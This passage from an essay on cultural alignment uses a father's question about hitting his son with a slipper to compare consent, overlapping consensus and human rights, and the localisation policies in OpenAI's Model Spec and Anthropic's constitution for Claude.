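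Consent works well for a man who wants to drink less. It doesn't settle the father's case, because he may consent to the church's advice but his son, whom it affects, hasn't. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to decide what a system should aim for, but this doesn't resolve Okin's concern about people who dissent within their own community.

Letting communities customise a model also brings back the risks of cultural alignment on a smaller scale, since each community can favour its own members and keep its own silly rules. The fourth principle guards against this. If a court, a professional body and a children's charity can all examine the church's chatbot, no single institution's ideology decides the matter. This depends on the overseers being independent of one another, which they won't be in a country where the government appoints the judges, licenses the charities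 and owns the newspapers.

### Principles that many traditions can accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, takes a position between setting one fixed minimum for all cultures and giving each culture its own values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can each endorse for their own reasons, and that they don't need to find the true morality. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's leading candidate is human rights, which thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended.

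He also considers asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the father or the son has a reason to consider both people's views of the slipper. In 2023, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with about 2,500 people. Participants who didn't know their position in a group were more likely to choose an AI assistant that gave priority to the worst-off members.

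Human rights add a principle that the floor lacks, one that protects people who aren't using the model. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to protect children from "all forms of physical or mental violence". The committee that monitors the convention interprets this as a ban on all physical punishment. Yet most of the countries that ratified it still let parents hit children at home. Governments ratified the convention, but 70% of the people in the father's country would presumably vote against a ban on physical punishment.

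A partial consensus is still useful. Hardly any tradition holds that parents *must* hit their children, and most value patience and a child's respect for grandparents. A model could therefore decline to explain how to use the slipper and still give advice that fits the family. It could tell the father what the law allows and what research has found. It could suggest that the boy apologise to his grandmother, do his homework at the kitchen table where she can watch him, and lose his football if he lies again. It might also help the father explain this to the grandmother without implying that she raised her own children badly.

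This answer draws heavily on local knowledge, and the father's culture affects nearly every sentence. But the refusal to help with the slipper doesn't come from his culture, and a developer should admit that.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow to vary

OpenAI has the more explicit policy on local variation. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes a programme for governments that want their own version of OpenAI's models. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

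The limits come from the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Its "red-line principles" apply to every use of the models and prohibit using them for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or for "targeted or scaled exclusion". OpenAI rewrote much of the Spec on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

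OpenAI makes stricter promises about its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It says localisation in these products may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must state in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also flag anything it has added. This is close to the honest compliance that Kazeev and Phan ask for.

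So the father should get the same facts about smacking as a father in Sweden, which banned it in 1979. It is less clear whether he should get the same advice, because advice is neither a fact nor a matter of tone. OpenAI also wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values", but it doesn't explain how they can if only language and tone may change.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values in the October revision, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes both attending to the people an answer affects and following relevant social norms. In the father's case, these two aims conflict. Newsroom America also reports that the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't guess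 what a user wants to hear. His nationality alone would then not justify recommending the slipper.

The new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets the model point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help him reflect, as when he might regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. This approach suits choices that would mainly harm the user, but any harm from the father's choice would fall on his son. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A case like the father's would have been more instructive.

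The biggest gap is in products that outside developers build on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI encouraged these developers to follow the stricter promises but did not require it, and that most of the Spec's rules are still defaults they can change. A ministry could build a parenting adviser or a hiring tool on an OpenAI model and slant it considerably without crossing a red line. The ban on exclusion might cover a hiring tool designed to reject foreigners, but a tool that marks them down for mentioning pay too early would probably go unnoticed, because nobody designed it to exclude anyone.

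Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. The January 2026 version absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and lets businesses adjust many other defaults. Anthropic wants people of many traditions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinion to itself, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

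Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a list of what may differ between countries. Claude's answer to the father would depend on whether it treated smacking as a contested moral question or an empirical one, and the question is partly both. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh harm to third parties, which gives the son some protection that Kazeev and Phan's four standards don't. Claude's judgement can handle cases that rule-writers didn't foresee, but an outsider can't check it against a published rule, and it may have its own cultural default.

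These documents describe what the companies intend. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Researchers could fairly easily test OpenAI's promise about facts by asking the localised and ordinary versions of ChatGPT the father's question in the same language and comparing which findings each version mentions or leaves out.
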